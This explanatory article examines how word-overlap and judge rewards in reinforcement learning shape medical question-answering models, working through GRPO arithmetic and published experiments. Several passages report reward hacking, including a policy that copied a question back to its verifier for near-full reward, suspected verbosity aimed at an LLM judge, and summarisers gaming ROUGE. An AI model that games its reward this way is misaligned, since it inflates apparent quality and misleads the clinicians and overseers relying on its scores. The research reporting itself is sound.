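# Word-overlap and likelihood rewards in reinforcement learning for medical question answering

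## How a reference answer becomes a reward

A medical question-answering system writes answers to questions about symptoms, diagnosis or treatment. Developers usually start with a general language model, which can already continue any text, and fine-tune it by training it further on medical questions. One common form of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program gives each one a number, called the reward. An update to the model's parameters then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

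Medical datasets store a reference answer beside each question. One of the easiest rewards to compute is an overlap reward, which counts the words that the model's answer shares with the reference. Such a reward may favour short answers that match the reference but leave out something else a patient or clinician needs, such as a warning or a referral. This causes harm only if the reward favours such answers, training moves the model towards them, the answers lack something important, and the omission hurts someone. No known experiment tests this whole sequence. The first step can be worked out mostly by arithmetic, using only the definitions of the scores and the training algorithm.

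### One step of GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected reward. In the simplest setup, the whole answer receives a single number as its reward after the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and every earlier token receives nothing. This signal is very coarse because it doesn't show which words led to a good score.

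Most of the medical work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares the policy's answers with one another. One step runs as follows:

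1. Sample a group of answers to the same question from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, a medical system, used 8.
2. Compute a reward for each answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Update the parameters so that every token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

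An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

To limit the update, a clipping rule caps how much a single step can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a penalty term grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model. The original formula also averages over the tokens of each answer, so training discourages a long bad answer less per token than a short one.

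Only differences in score within the group matter. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, "however many of those rollouts [sampled answers] were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). On hard questions, an all-or-nothing reward will often produce eight zeros. Partial credit restores some variation, which is a large part of the appeal of graded scores.

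### Why free text is hard to score

GRPO became popular through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the training rewarded R1 for reaching correct answers and did not show it reasoning examples chosen by people. Mathematics and code suit this approach because a program can check the result. Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise.

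Multiple-choice medical questions can be scored the same way. *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards* (Qiu, Ting and colleagues, 2025) uses a pattern-matching rule to extract the model's chosen letter and then compares it with the stored letter, which requires no medical knowledge.

Answers are harder to grade when a question has no options to choose from. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a patient with heart failure, type 2 diabetes, an altered mental state and a blood glucose of 500 mg/dL, and ask for the first step in management. The reference answer is "IV NS", clinical shorthand for intravenous normal saline. A model might write the same thing in full, name the right fluid but add a caution about fluid overload in a failing heart, or recommend the wrong fluid. A physician could grade all of these answers, but not fast enough for training, where each reward must arrive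 before the next update. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, so a single pass requires grading about nine million answers.

The grader can be another language model or a verifier trained for the purpose, as in the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. The reward can also be the probability that the policy itself assigns to the reference answer. Overlap scores are simpler than any of these, since they take a few lines of code and need no second model in memory. Qiu and colleagues say that word overlap is more computationally efficient than a learned reward model and needs no domain-specific training. They also describe the learned reward model as a source of noise.

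Habit probably played a part too. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*, reviewed 113 studies of medical text generation and found the overlap score ROUGE in 74 of them and the related score BLEU in 60. They note that these scores cannot account for different wordings of the same meaning, but that researchers use them widely because they are easy to calculate. A team that already reports ROUGE on its test set can reuse the same code as its reward function.

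### Five ways to count shared words

The table below applies the five common scores to one invented pair of answers. The reference answer is "iron deficiency anemia" and the model's answer is "anemia from iron deficiency", which means the same thing. P is precision, the share of the model's answer that matches the reference, and R is recall, the share of the reference that appears in the model's answer.

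| Score | Formula | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the texts are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |
| Token F1 | 2PR ÷ (P + R), counting single words | P = 3/4, R = 3/3, F1 = 0.86 |
| BLEU, up to word pairs | brevity penalty × √(p₁ × p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the answer's single words and word pairs that occur in the reference | 1 × √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.50 |
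| ROUGE-L | 2PR ÷ (P + R), counting the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order | series of 2 words, P = 2/4, R = 2/3, score = 0.57 |

The same correct answer therefore scores anywhere from 0 to 0.86, depending on the formula. In this example, the two scores that ignore word order are the highest.

BLEU usually uses sequences of one to four words and takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, so the score is zero if any precision is zero. The answer in the table shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so it would score zero. Even a verbatim copy of a three-word reference contains no four-word sequence to count, so software has to adjust the formula for such short texts. BLEU also needs a brevity penalty because a system could otherwise get perfect precision by printing a single word that is likely to be in the reference. The penalty is 1 when the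 answer is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter answer it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

ROUGE is a family of scores that Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004) to compare a machine's summary with summaries by people. The "R" and "O" stand for "recall-oriented", and some versions measure only recall. The table gives the balanced version of ROUGE-L, which also includes precision.

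BERTScore, the best-known embedding-based score, uses the language model BERT to represent words as vectors. It computes precision, recall and F1 from the similarity of these vectors, so different words with related meanings can earn credit.

Literal matching can fail badly on clinical shorthand, as the "IV NS" question shows. Qiu and colleagues point out that "Administer intravenous normal saline" gets a Jaccard score of 0 because it shares no word with the reference. They also mention the answer "Start IV dextrose-containing fluids", which would give sugar to a patient whose blood sugar is already dangerously high. By the same formula, that answer scores 0.2, because it has one word in common with the reference out of five distinct words in all. In a group containing both answers, GRPO would push the policy away from saline and towards dextrose.

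### How length enters

Suppose an answer contains all n words of the reference and m other words, with no repetitions. The two texts share n words and use n + m between them, so the Jaccard score is n/(n + m). For token F1, precision is n/(n + m) and recall is 1, which gives 2n/(2n + m). ROUGE-L equals F1 if the reference words appear in their original order. Both expressions fall as m grows, regardless of which words are added, so a filler word lowers the score as much as the name of a dangerous drug interaction.

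If the reference answer is again "iron deficiency anemia" and the model answers "iron deficiency anemia, arrange a colonoscopy", the three extra words cut the Jaccard score from 1 to 0.50 and token F1 from 1 to 0.67. In an older adult, the advice to arrange a colonoscopy can be the most important part of the reply, because unexplained iron deficiency may be the first sign of a bleeding bowel tumour.

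Comparing answers within a group strengthens the effect. If four sampled answers all contain the full three-word reference and add zero, one, two and three further words, their Jaccard rewards are 1.00, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, and their advantages are +1.53, +0.20, −0.60 and −1.13. The update makes the two longest answers less likely, even though all four name the right diagnosis.

Long references do not by themselves remove this pressure. Three extra words hardly change the score of a hundred-word answer, so the raw rewards would be nearly equal, at 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. But dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out again, to advantages of +1.35, +0.44, −0.46 and −1.33. The pressure is weaker in practice because long answers rarely match the reference completely. They differ in how many of its words they contain, and those differences will usually outweigh the effect of a few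 extra words.

A policy also writes without seeing the reference, so a more realistic case is a partly matching answer that could continue. Let k be the number of shared words so far, a the length of the answer and n the length of the reference. Token F1 is then 2k/(a + n). If the next word has a probability p of matching a reference word not yet covered, the expected score after adding it is 2(k + p)/(a + n + 1). This is higher than the current score only when p is greater than k/(a + n), which is half the current F1. For an answer with an F1 of 0.4, another word therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 20% chance of matching. Once the answer covers the whole reference, p is zero and any further word lowers the score.

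The reward therefore pushes answers towards the reference in both length and vocabulary. A three-word reference favours terse answers, but a 200-word reference can make answers longer, provided the added words are likely to appear in it.

BLEU penalizes both extra and missing words. Extra words lower its precisions, and an answer shorter than the reference incurs a brevity penalty. Against the three-word reference, "iron deficiency" has perfect precision on single words and pairs, but the penalty cuts its score to 61 per cent. The score for "anemia", judged on single words, falls to 14 per cent. A score based only on recall gives full marks to any answer that contains the whole reference, however much text surrounds it, so the easiest way to score well is to write as much as possible.

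The reward's pressure on answer length therefore depends on the length of the references, which varies a good deal across medical datasets. Qiu and colleagues used open-ended questions from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project, and they describe their training data as direct questions with short, factual answers, such as the two-word "IV NS". Zhang and colleagues trained on another dataset from the same project, which turns exam questions from MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA into free-text form. The 10,000 hard questions they selected have answers ranging from under 5 characters to over 400, or about sixty to seventy words. Only 353 reference answers in that dataset are 20 characters or shorter. Two teams can thus use data from the same project and similar rewards, yet put different pressure on length. How much a given model responds to that pressure depends on how strongly the algorithm limits changes to the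 model, what else the reward includes and how long training lasts.

### A yardstick for systems, a target for training

None of these scores was originally a reward for medical answers. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed their score as a quick and inexpensive substitute for human evaluation of translation systems, which could take months. It was meant to compare finished systems over a whole test set. Accidents of wording largely average out over thousands of sentences, so a developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can tolerate many wrong scores on single sentences.

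During training, GRPO compares several answers to one question at a time, so a metric's errors do not average out as they do when comparing whole systems. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured these errors for news summaries. They used existing ratings for 500 articles, each with one human-written and four machine-written summaries. Five crowd workers had rated each summary. Earlier work had found ROUGE reliable for comparing whole systems, but its rank correlation with the human ratings of single summaries was only 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the version. The study counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two for its article. By this standard, 39 per cent of the summaries that ROUGE-L identified as good were good. BLEU did about as well, and cosine similarity between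 BERT vectors was only slightly better.

These were crowd workers judging news, and clinicians judging medical answers might agree with the scores more or less than they did. But Böhm and colleagues compared several texts written for the same input, and GRPO relies on the same kind of comparison. They also distinguish a good metric, which has to rank texts of every quality level, from a good reward, which mainly has to tell the best texts from the mediocre and bad ones.

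Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, had framed the problem as two conditions that a score should meet. Texts that people consider good should score high, and texts that score high should be ones that people consider good. Comparisons of ordinary systems mostly test the first condition, because nobody has yet searched for bad texts with high scores, as optimisation in effect does. Their example was SPICE, a score that compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in the reference captions. SPICE agreed with human ratings better than older scores did, but training on it produced long captions full of repeated phrases, because it didn't measure how well a sentence read. They added a second score, CIDEr, that responds to wording, and raters strongly preferred the resulting captions.

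The use of word-overlap scores as rewards goes back to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015). They trained small neural networks for translation, summarisation and captioning directly on BLEU and ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts word pairs. Researchers had been training models to predict the next word but judging them by BLEU or ROUGE, so the paper proposed training on the same score used to judge them. This improved the models' results on that score.

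*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that refining Google's English-to-French system in this way raised its BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16 but did not improve its human ratings. Raters compared 500 examples side by side on a scale from 0 to 6 and gave the system 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it. Google's team noted that the sample was small and that people might not notice a gain of 0.81 BLEU, but it also named a mismatch between BLEU and real quality as a possible cause. It left the refinement out of its experiments on production data.

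The clearest early warning came from summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus and colleagues trained a news summariser with ROUGE-L as the reward. Their algorithm was a kind of forerunner of GRPO that used two summaries per article. It sampled one summary and reinforced it if it scored higher than the one the model produced by always taking the most likely next word. Five raters then judged each summary of 100 test articles on scales from 1 to 10.

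| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Raters found that the model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries, which also captured less of what mattered in the article. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken-off sentences. One about a Formula 1 race ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the far more readable summary from a model trained to predict the next word scored 41.58.

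That failure has little to do with terseness, since the reference summaries averaged 53 tokens. The threshold for token F1 would lead one to expect scraps of likely words when a long reference is only partly covered. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The combined objective kept part of the ROUGE gain and had the best human ratings of the three, so an overlap reward need not ruin a model if something else in training keeps the language coherent.

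Researchers first responded by adding to ROUGE. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), Pasunuru and Bansal gave extra weight to important phrases and a further reward to summaries that followed logically from the reference. Raters found the resulting summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier summariser. Later work replaced ROUGE altogether. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues compared rewards without using them to train the summariser, by sampling up to 2,048 summaries and keeping the one with the highest score. Human judges found the summaries selected by ROUGE clearly worse than those selected by reward models trained on human preferences, and with ROUGE, quality began to fall much sooner as the number of samples increased.

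Most of these systems were small by present standards, and a current language model is unlikely to start producing unfinished sentences. But the scores are still calculated the same way, and one result from translation is directly relevant to omissions. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) replaced BLEU as the reward with BLEURT, a version of BERT fine-tuned on human judgements of quality. Raters compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese into English, partly on coverage, which is low when a translation leaves out part of the meaning. Coverage improved under the new reward, although fluency did not improve significantly and the gains in adequacy were uneven. BLEU fell for all three languages, from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese, so the more complete translations shared fewer words with the reference.

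## Jaccard rewards and answers of seven tokens

Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an overlap reward shortens answers. They trained the same model on medical questions with different rewards for the open-ended ones. The average answer shrank from about 70 tokens to fewer than 7 with a Jaccard reward and grew to 368 with a judge reward.

### The training runs

The team started from three general-purpose models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The training data contained 18,600 multiple-choice questions (9,000 in English and 9,600 in Chinese) and 16,000 open-ended ones from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project. To remove easy questions, the team had untrained models answer each question 16 times and dropped those they always got right.

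The team trained each of the three models in three separate runs, one on multiple-choice questions, one on open-ended questions and one on both. Multiple-choice answers earned a reward of 1 or 0, and open-ended answers earned their Jaccard score. The 7B model had further runs on the mixed data. In one, Jaccard scores below 0.6 became 0 and all others became 1. In another, the team replaced Jaccard with a reward from a 7B judge model that Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, had trained to compare an answer with the reference and reply YES or NO.

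The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed for mathematics and described in *DAPO* (2025). It computes advantages as GRPO does but changes the following:

- It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions that can teach the model something.
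- It lets a single update raise a word's probability by up to 28 per cent, where 20 per cent is the usual limit, so unlikely wordings can spread faster.
- It drops the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.
- It gives every token in the group equal weight, so a long bad answer no longer gets off lightly per token.
- It subtracts a penalty from answers that come close to the maximum length.

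The length penalty can't explain the short answers. Qiu and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens and applied the penalty only to the last 64, so a 70-token answer was far too short to incur it. The other changes probably made it easier for answer length to change. There was no drift penalty to keep the model close to its original style, and equal weighting discouraged every token of a long, low-scoring answer at full strength. Ordinary GRPO with a strong drift penalty might have shortened the answers less.

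Discarding groups whose answers all receive the same reward also affects the two versions of the Jaccard reward differently. If all 16 sampled answers are correct but some are longer than others, their scores differ under the graded reward, so the group stays in the batch and training continues to favour the shorter answers. With the 0.6 threshold, the group is discarded as soon as every answer passes.

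### From 70 tokens to 7

The team tested the 7B model on 1,000 held-out questions from the same open-ended dataset, with GPT-4o grading the answers.

| Training of the 7B model | Correct, according to GPT-4o | Mean tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 70.20 |
| Multiple-choice only | 54.0% | 50.25 |
| Open-ended only, binary Jaccard | 50.1% | 6.64 |
| Both, binary Jaccard | 54.4% | 6.64 |
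| Both, judge reward | 60.1% | 368.24 |

The last two rows are the best comparison because those runs used the same questions but rewarded open-ended answers differently. One run's answers were 55 times as long as the other's. The shorter answers, at 6.64 tokens, may be only three to five words, since medical terms often take several tokens. That is about the length one would expect from a reward that falls with every word that isn't in a short reference answer.

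The evidence is limited to one run per condition, and the paper reports lengths for only one model. The two Jaccard runs have the same average length to two decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The paper also gives no length for the graded version of the reward, although its text describes 6.64 tokens as the result for "Jaccard similarity" in general.

The Jaccard reward did little for accuracy on these questions. Training on open-ended questions alone added 0.7 percentage points, which is well within sampling error. Training on multiple-choice questions alone reached 54.0%, and adding 16,000 open-ended questions raised that by only 0.4 points. Qiu and colleagues stress a different comparison, in which the mixture beat open-ended training alone by 4.3 points.

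The open-ended questions looked more useful on multiple-choice tests. Training the 7B model on them with graded Jaccard raised its average accuracy from 65.2% to 68.27%. Multiple-choice training alone raised it to 69.79%, and the mixed data raised it to 72.38%. The model evidently learned something from the reward despite the reward's errors, although the mixed run also had nearly twice as many questions.

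Su and colleagues had less success with Jaccard. They trained a 7B model on school mathematics and on college exam questions from many subjects, including medicine, and compared Jaccard with a simpler reward that gives 1 if the response contains the reference answer. Across three training algorithms and both datasets, Jaccard did worse in all six comparisons, by 3.6 to 15.5 points. With one algorithm, training on Jaccard left the model slightly worse at mathematics than before. They attribute Jaccard's results to redundant words, which lower the score of correct answers. This would hurt most where a model needs to write out its working.

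A containment reward removes the penalty for extra words, but it can encourage a model to add guesses. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical questions and gave full reward whenever the reference appeared somewhere in the answer. The model learned to give several candidate answers where one was called for. Its accuracy fell from 43.19% to 25.22% according to a language model instructed to penalise this. The same base model became terse under a different matching rule, so short answers are not a general result of reinforcement learning on medical questions.

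### Were the long answers hacked or better?

Qiu and colleagues are suspicious of the 368-token answers. They argue that GPT-4o gives long answers higher scores whatever their quality, and that the judge-trained model's verbosity suggests reward hacking. If so, its 60.1% is inflated and the terse model's 54.4% is more accurate. But the longer answers may instead have been right more often.

The team had some reason to be suspicious. In preliminary runs, they used a smaller verifier from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project as the judge, and the policy learned to repeat the question. One question described a hairy, dark patch on a young man's chest and asked for the diagnosis, which was Becker's nevus. The policy copied the question back without naming any disease and received 0.9844 out of 1. This is clearly reward hacking, but it happened with a different judge. The paper shows no examples of the 368-token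 answers, so the suspicion that they are also reward hacking is based on their length and on other research about judges.

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to remove exam questions that might have more than one right answer, then converted the rest into open-ended questions. The grader therefore only has to decide whether an answer agrees with a short reference, which requires less subjective judgment than grading an essay. In 200 gradings that Chen and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-4o was right 94.5 to 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 to 74.5 per cent for string matching.

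Those error rates can't settle whether length bias explains the 5.7-point gap between the two models, but they show how much bias that explanation requires. If GPT-4o misgraded 5.5 per cent of the long answers, always by marking a wrong answer as right, the long answers would gain 5.5 points. Length bias could then explain nearly all of the gap, but only if the short answers gained nothing from grading errors. However, the hand-checked answers came from other models, and a policy trained against a judge may have learned to write answers that fool graders more often.

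Length can also improve accuracy, because a model that writes out its reasoning can correct itself. Chen and colleagues trained one version of an 8B model to answer directly, in 82 tokens on average, and another to answer after a long chain of thought, in 712. After reinforcement learning, the direct version got 66.4% on MedQA's exam questions and the chain-of-thought version got 72.6%. Multiple-choice scoring compares letters, so a preference for long text can't have produced this difference. If the 6.64 tokens cover everything the model wrote, they leave no room for such reasoning.

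The judge's design supports the same conclusion. Su and colleagues show it only the last non-empty line of the response and tell it to say NO if the solution is unclear. Used this way, it can't reward long reasoning in earlier lines unless that reasoning improves the last line. Qiu and colleagues don't make clear in their paper whether they cut responses the same way.

The judge-trained model has no clear advantage in the other results. It averaged 71.19% on the multiple-choice tests, about the same as the model trained with binary Jaccard, which averaged 71.33%. If it had become much better at medicine, it should have improved there too. It might have learned to reason only on open-ended questions, or to mention several possible diagnoses and let GPT-4o find the right one. A physician could distinguish these explanations by reading a few dozen answers. For now, a real improvement and some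 score inflation are both plausible, and length alone is weak evidence of hacking. The terse answers raise a similar suspicion because open-ended training cut answer length by nine tenths and barely changed accuracy.

### What the reward pays for in the saline example

Reference answers in the open-ended data could be as short as "IV NS", the saline answer for the patient with heart failure and a blood glucose of 500 mg/dL. The answers in the table below are invented, except for the reference and the spelled-out version that Qiu and colleagues score at 0. The scores ignore case and punctuation.

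| Answer | Jaccard score | Reward with the 0.6 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| IV NS | 1 | 1 |
| IV NS slowly | 2/3 | 1 |
| IV NS, 250 ml | 2/4 | 0 |
| IV D5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Give IV NS, check potassium before insulin | 2/7 | 0 |
| Administer intravenous normal saline | 0 | 0 |

D5, a 5 per cent dextrose (sugar) solution, is the wrong fluid here. The consensus report *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* recommends starting with saline or a similar balanced solution and adding dextrose only when blood glucose has fallen below 250 mg/dL. Yet "IV D5" scores higher than the answer that names the right fluid and adds a potassium check. The check matters because insulin lowers blood potassium. *Updates in the Management of Hyperglycemic Crisis* recommends measuring potassium before giving insulin and delaying the insulin if the level is below 3.3 mEq/L.

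The volume of fluid also matters. The consensus report recommends 500 to 1,000 ml an hour at first, but only for patients without heart or kidney problems. For patients with heart failure, it advises caution and smaller amounts, such as 250 ml at a time, because too much fluid can overload the heart. The question mentions heart failure, but "IV NS" gives no volume. A model that adds "250 ml" loses half its graded reward and all of its thresholded reward.

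If a group contained only the last three answers in the table, graded rewards would give "IV D5" an advantage of +0.86, the answer with the potassium check +0.54 and the spelled-out saline answer −1.40. The update would again favour the wrong fluid. The threshold would prevent this harmful update by removing partial credit, since all three rewards would be 0 and DAPO would discard the group.

The same mechanism may explain an encouraging detail in the paper, that the model still answered this question with "Administer intravenous normal saline" after training on mixed data. If all 16 sampled answers had spelled out the words this way, they would all have scored 0, and the question would have had no effect on training.

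Spelling errors in the reference answers cause similar problems. The model's answer "Peutz-Jeghers syndrome" scores only 1/3 because the reference omits the "s" in "Jeghers", so a correct diagnosis gets the same score as the wrong fluid. "Penicillamine", the correct drug name, scores 0 because the reference misspells it as "Pencillamine".

### How the threshold changes the pressure

The Jaccard score of an answer with all n reference words and m others is n/(n + m), which reaches the 0.6 threshold when m is no more than two thirds of n. A one-word reference therefore allows no extra words, a two-word reference allows one, and a ten-word reference allows six. Within this limit, the reward doesn't favor shorter answers, so "IV NS slowly" earns as much as "IV NS". An answer with more extra words gets no reward. The references in this dataset are short, so a few extra words are enough to lose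 the reward, which fits the average answer length of 6.64 tokens.

With longer references, an answer can pass even when a crucial word is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "Both Sensitivity and Specificity increase." The answer "Both sensitivity and specificity decrease" would share four of six distinct words and score 0.67, which is above the threshold, so it would earn full reward for saying the opposite. In general, substituting one word in a reference of n distinct words gives a score of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is at least 0.6 when n is four or more.

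A threshold also discards information about how good the passing answers are. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this in a task where a model draws a box around an object in an image. On the strictest test, the model trained on the full overlap score succeeded about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for training with a threshold of 0.75 and 2 per cent with a threshold of 0.5. The thresholded runs also used a different algorithm, however. A box with greater overlap is a better answer, so the discarded detail was useful. With word overlap, an answer may go from a good match to a perfect one by dropping a useful caution, so a threshold that removes the reward for this may do no harm.

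With a graded reward, a model can earn partial credit without getting more answers right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent whose F1 reward held steady at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Qiu and colleagues found little difference between graded and binary Jaccard rewards on multiple-choice tests, with averages of 72.38% and 71.33% respectively.

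Later systems still reward overlap but are designed to give credit for synonyms too. *Med-Evo* (2026), which trains medical models that take images as well as text, combines Jaccard with exact match and an embedding reward for open-ended answers. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, replace words with codes from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary that gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same code. Their score is the F1 between the codes in the answer and those in the reference.

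Concept F1 helps with synonyms that the software recognises, but it still penalises answers for each extra medical concept. Only filler words without a medical code no longer lower the score. If the software found one concept in the saline reference and three in the answer that adds potassium and insulin, the concept F1 would be 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5.

Tanna and Jindal add a judge reward to cover safety and evidence, which concept overlap can't detect. They chose the weights, 0.6 for the judge and 0.3 for the overlap, by how closely the combined reward tracked exact-match correctness on a separate set of answers. As published, the formula for the judge reward measures only how certain the judge is of its score, so an answer that the judge is certain deserves 0 would get the full reward. Their 3.8B model gave the exact reference answer to 59.2% of the test questions when the judge's weight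 was set to zero, and 70.0% with the combined reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers reached 68.0%, which was not significantly different from the combined reward's result.

### Does the terseness carry over to conversations?

A short answer to an exam question may be complete, as "Becker's nevus" is when the question asks only for a diagnosis. Such short answers are more worrying if the model also gives them to patients. The paper comes closest to testing this with a sample of 100 dialogues from HealthBench, which grades replies to health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, did the grading.

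| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6659 | 0.7286 | 0.8693 |
| Multiple-choice only | 0.6202 | 0.7385 | 0.8745 |
| Open-ended only, graded Jaccard | 0.5623 | 0.7234 | 0.7780 |
| Both, graded Jaccard | 0.5760 | 0.6934 | 0.8341 |
| Both, binary Jaccard | not tested | 0.7448 | not tested |
| Both, judge reward | not tested | 0.7234 | not tested |

All six runs with graded Jaccard scored lower than both the untrained model and the same model trained only on multiple-choice questions. The largest falls were about 0.10 for the 3B model and 0.09 for Qwen3-4B, both after training on open-ended questions alone. Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between short factual questions and multi-turn dialogues, made worse by a reward that favours concise answers.

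Several results complicate that explanation. Multiple-choice training without any overlap reward lowered the 3B model's score by 0.046. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-7B and learned from a verifier's judgements, scored only 0.5642, so a much lower score after medical fine-tuning can have other causes. (The last model in the comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had no medical fine-tuning and scored 0.4116.) The mixed-data run with binary Jaccard rose from 0.7286 to 0.7448, the best result of any 7B model in the table, even though its exam answers averaged 6.64 tokens.

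The rise in score may be due to chance. The paper gives no error margins, and if the scores of individual dialogues had a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over 100 of them would have a standard error of 0.025. But seven-token replies could hardly satisfy many of the physicians' criteria, so even if the score didn't change, the model probably still wrote full replies in conversations and kept its terse style for questions that looked like its training data. The paper doesn't report reply lengths on HealthBench, which would show whether it did.

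Multiple-choice training supports the idea that style depends on format. The reward required only a letter, yet the trained model still wrote 50 tokens on average on open-ended questions. But style can also carry over between formats, at least when both ask for brief answers. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues asked their containment-trained model for a ranked list, it kept putting several answers into one item, as it had before, and its accuracy on lists fell from 39.96% to 3.59%.

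The cleanest comparison in Qiu and colleagues' paper uses the same 18,600 exam questions in different forms. The 7B model scored 0.7385 on the dialogues after training on all the questions in multiple-choice form. Converting the English half to open-ended form, with graded Jaccard as the reward, lowered the score to 0.7205, and converting the Chinese half as well lowered it to 0.6597. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests also fell, from 69.79% to 66.54% and then to 63.11%, below the untrained model's accuracy. The medical content stayed the same, so the training format or the reward must have caused the decline, but the experiment changed both together.

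The Jaccard reward may not have worked as intended on the Chinese questions. The paper names a standard English word splitter, which relies mainly on spaces and punctuation. Chinese has no spaces between words, so unless the team segmented the text first, a whole phrase would count as one word and Jaccard would come close to exact match.

None of these experiments measured harm. No clinician read the replies, and nobody counted missing warnings or referrals. A lower HealthBench score could reflect an omitted warning, a factual error or a poor manner with patients. There is good evidence that a Jaccard reward with short references makes a model terse on similar questions, but much weaker evidence that the model then leaves important things out of a conversation. Two runs are known to have produced seven-token exam answers. The paper gives a HealthBench score for only one of them, the run on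 mixed data, and that score did not fall.

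## Med-U1 and the choice between BLEU, ROUGE-L and exact match

In the Jaccard experiments, the references were short, and training shortened the answers to match. Zhang and colleagues had nearly the opposite problem with Med-U1. Their model already wrote short answers, but many references were full sentences. The short answers got BLEU scores close to zero, so the team kept them and changed the reward.

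Med-U1 trains two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO on multiple-choice questions, medical calculations and open-ended questions. The prompt requires the reasoning in one tagged section and the answer in another, and the correctness reward depends only on the answer section.

### Did "6:01" deserve credit?

Med-U1 illustrates BLEU's failure with a question about the weights of the fetus and the placenta. The reference answer is a 20-word sentence that gives their ratio as about 6:1 at term. The model answered "6:01" and received a BLEU score of 0.01.

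A human marker would probably have accepted the answer. As a ratio, 6:01 equals 6:1, although the extra zero makes it look like a time. Spreadsheets add the same zero when they format a ratio as a time, so it may not have come from the model. The short answer also drops "at term" and "typically", which matters little if the question already covered them.

The zero hardly affected the score, however, because BLEU penalises short answers. Its brevity penalty for one word against a 20-word reference is e^(1 − 20), or about six billionths, so a correctly written "6:1" would also have scored almost nothing. (The reported 0.01 probably depends on how the software splits or smooths very short texts.) A full sentence with the wrong ratio would have scored far higher.

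Zhang and colleagues report that training on BLEU ended in a "catastrophic training collapse" once the model stopped finding answers with higher rewards. The way GRPO handles near-identical scores could explain this. The model learns nothing from answers with tied scores, but a gap as small as 0.001 can produce a full-sized update.

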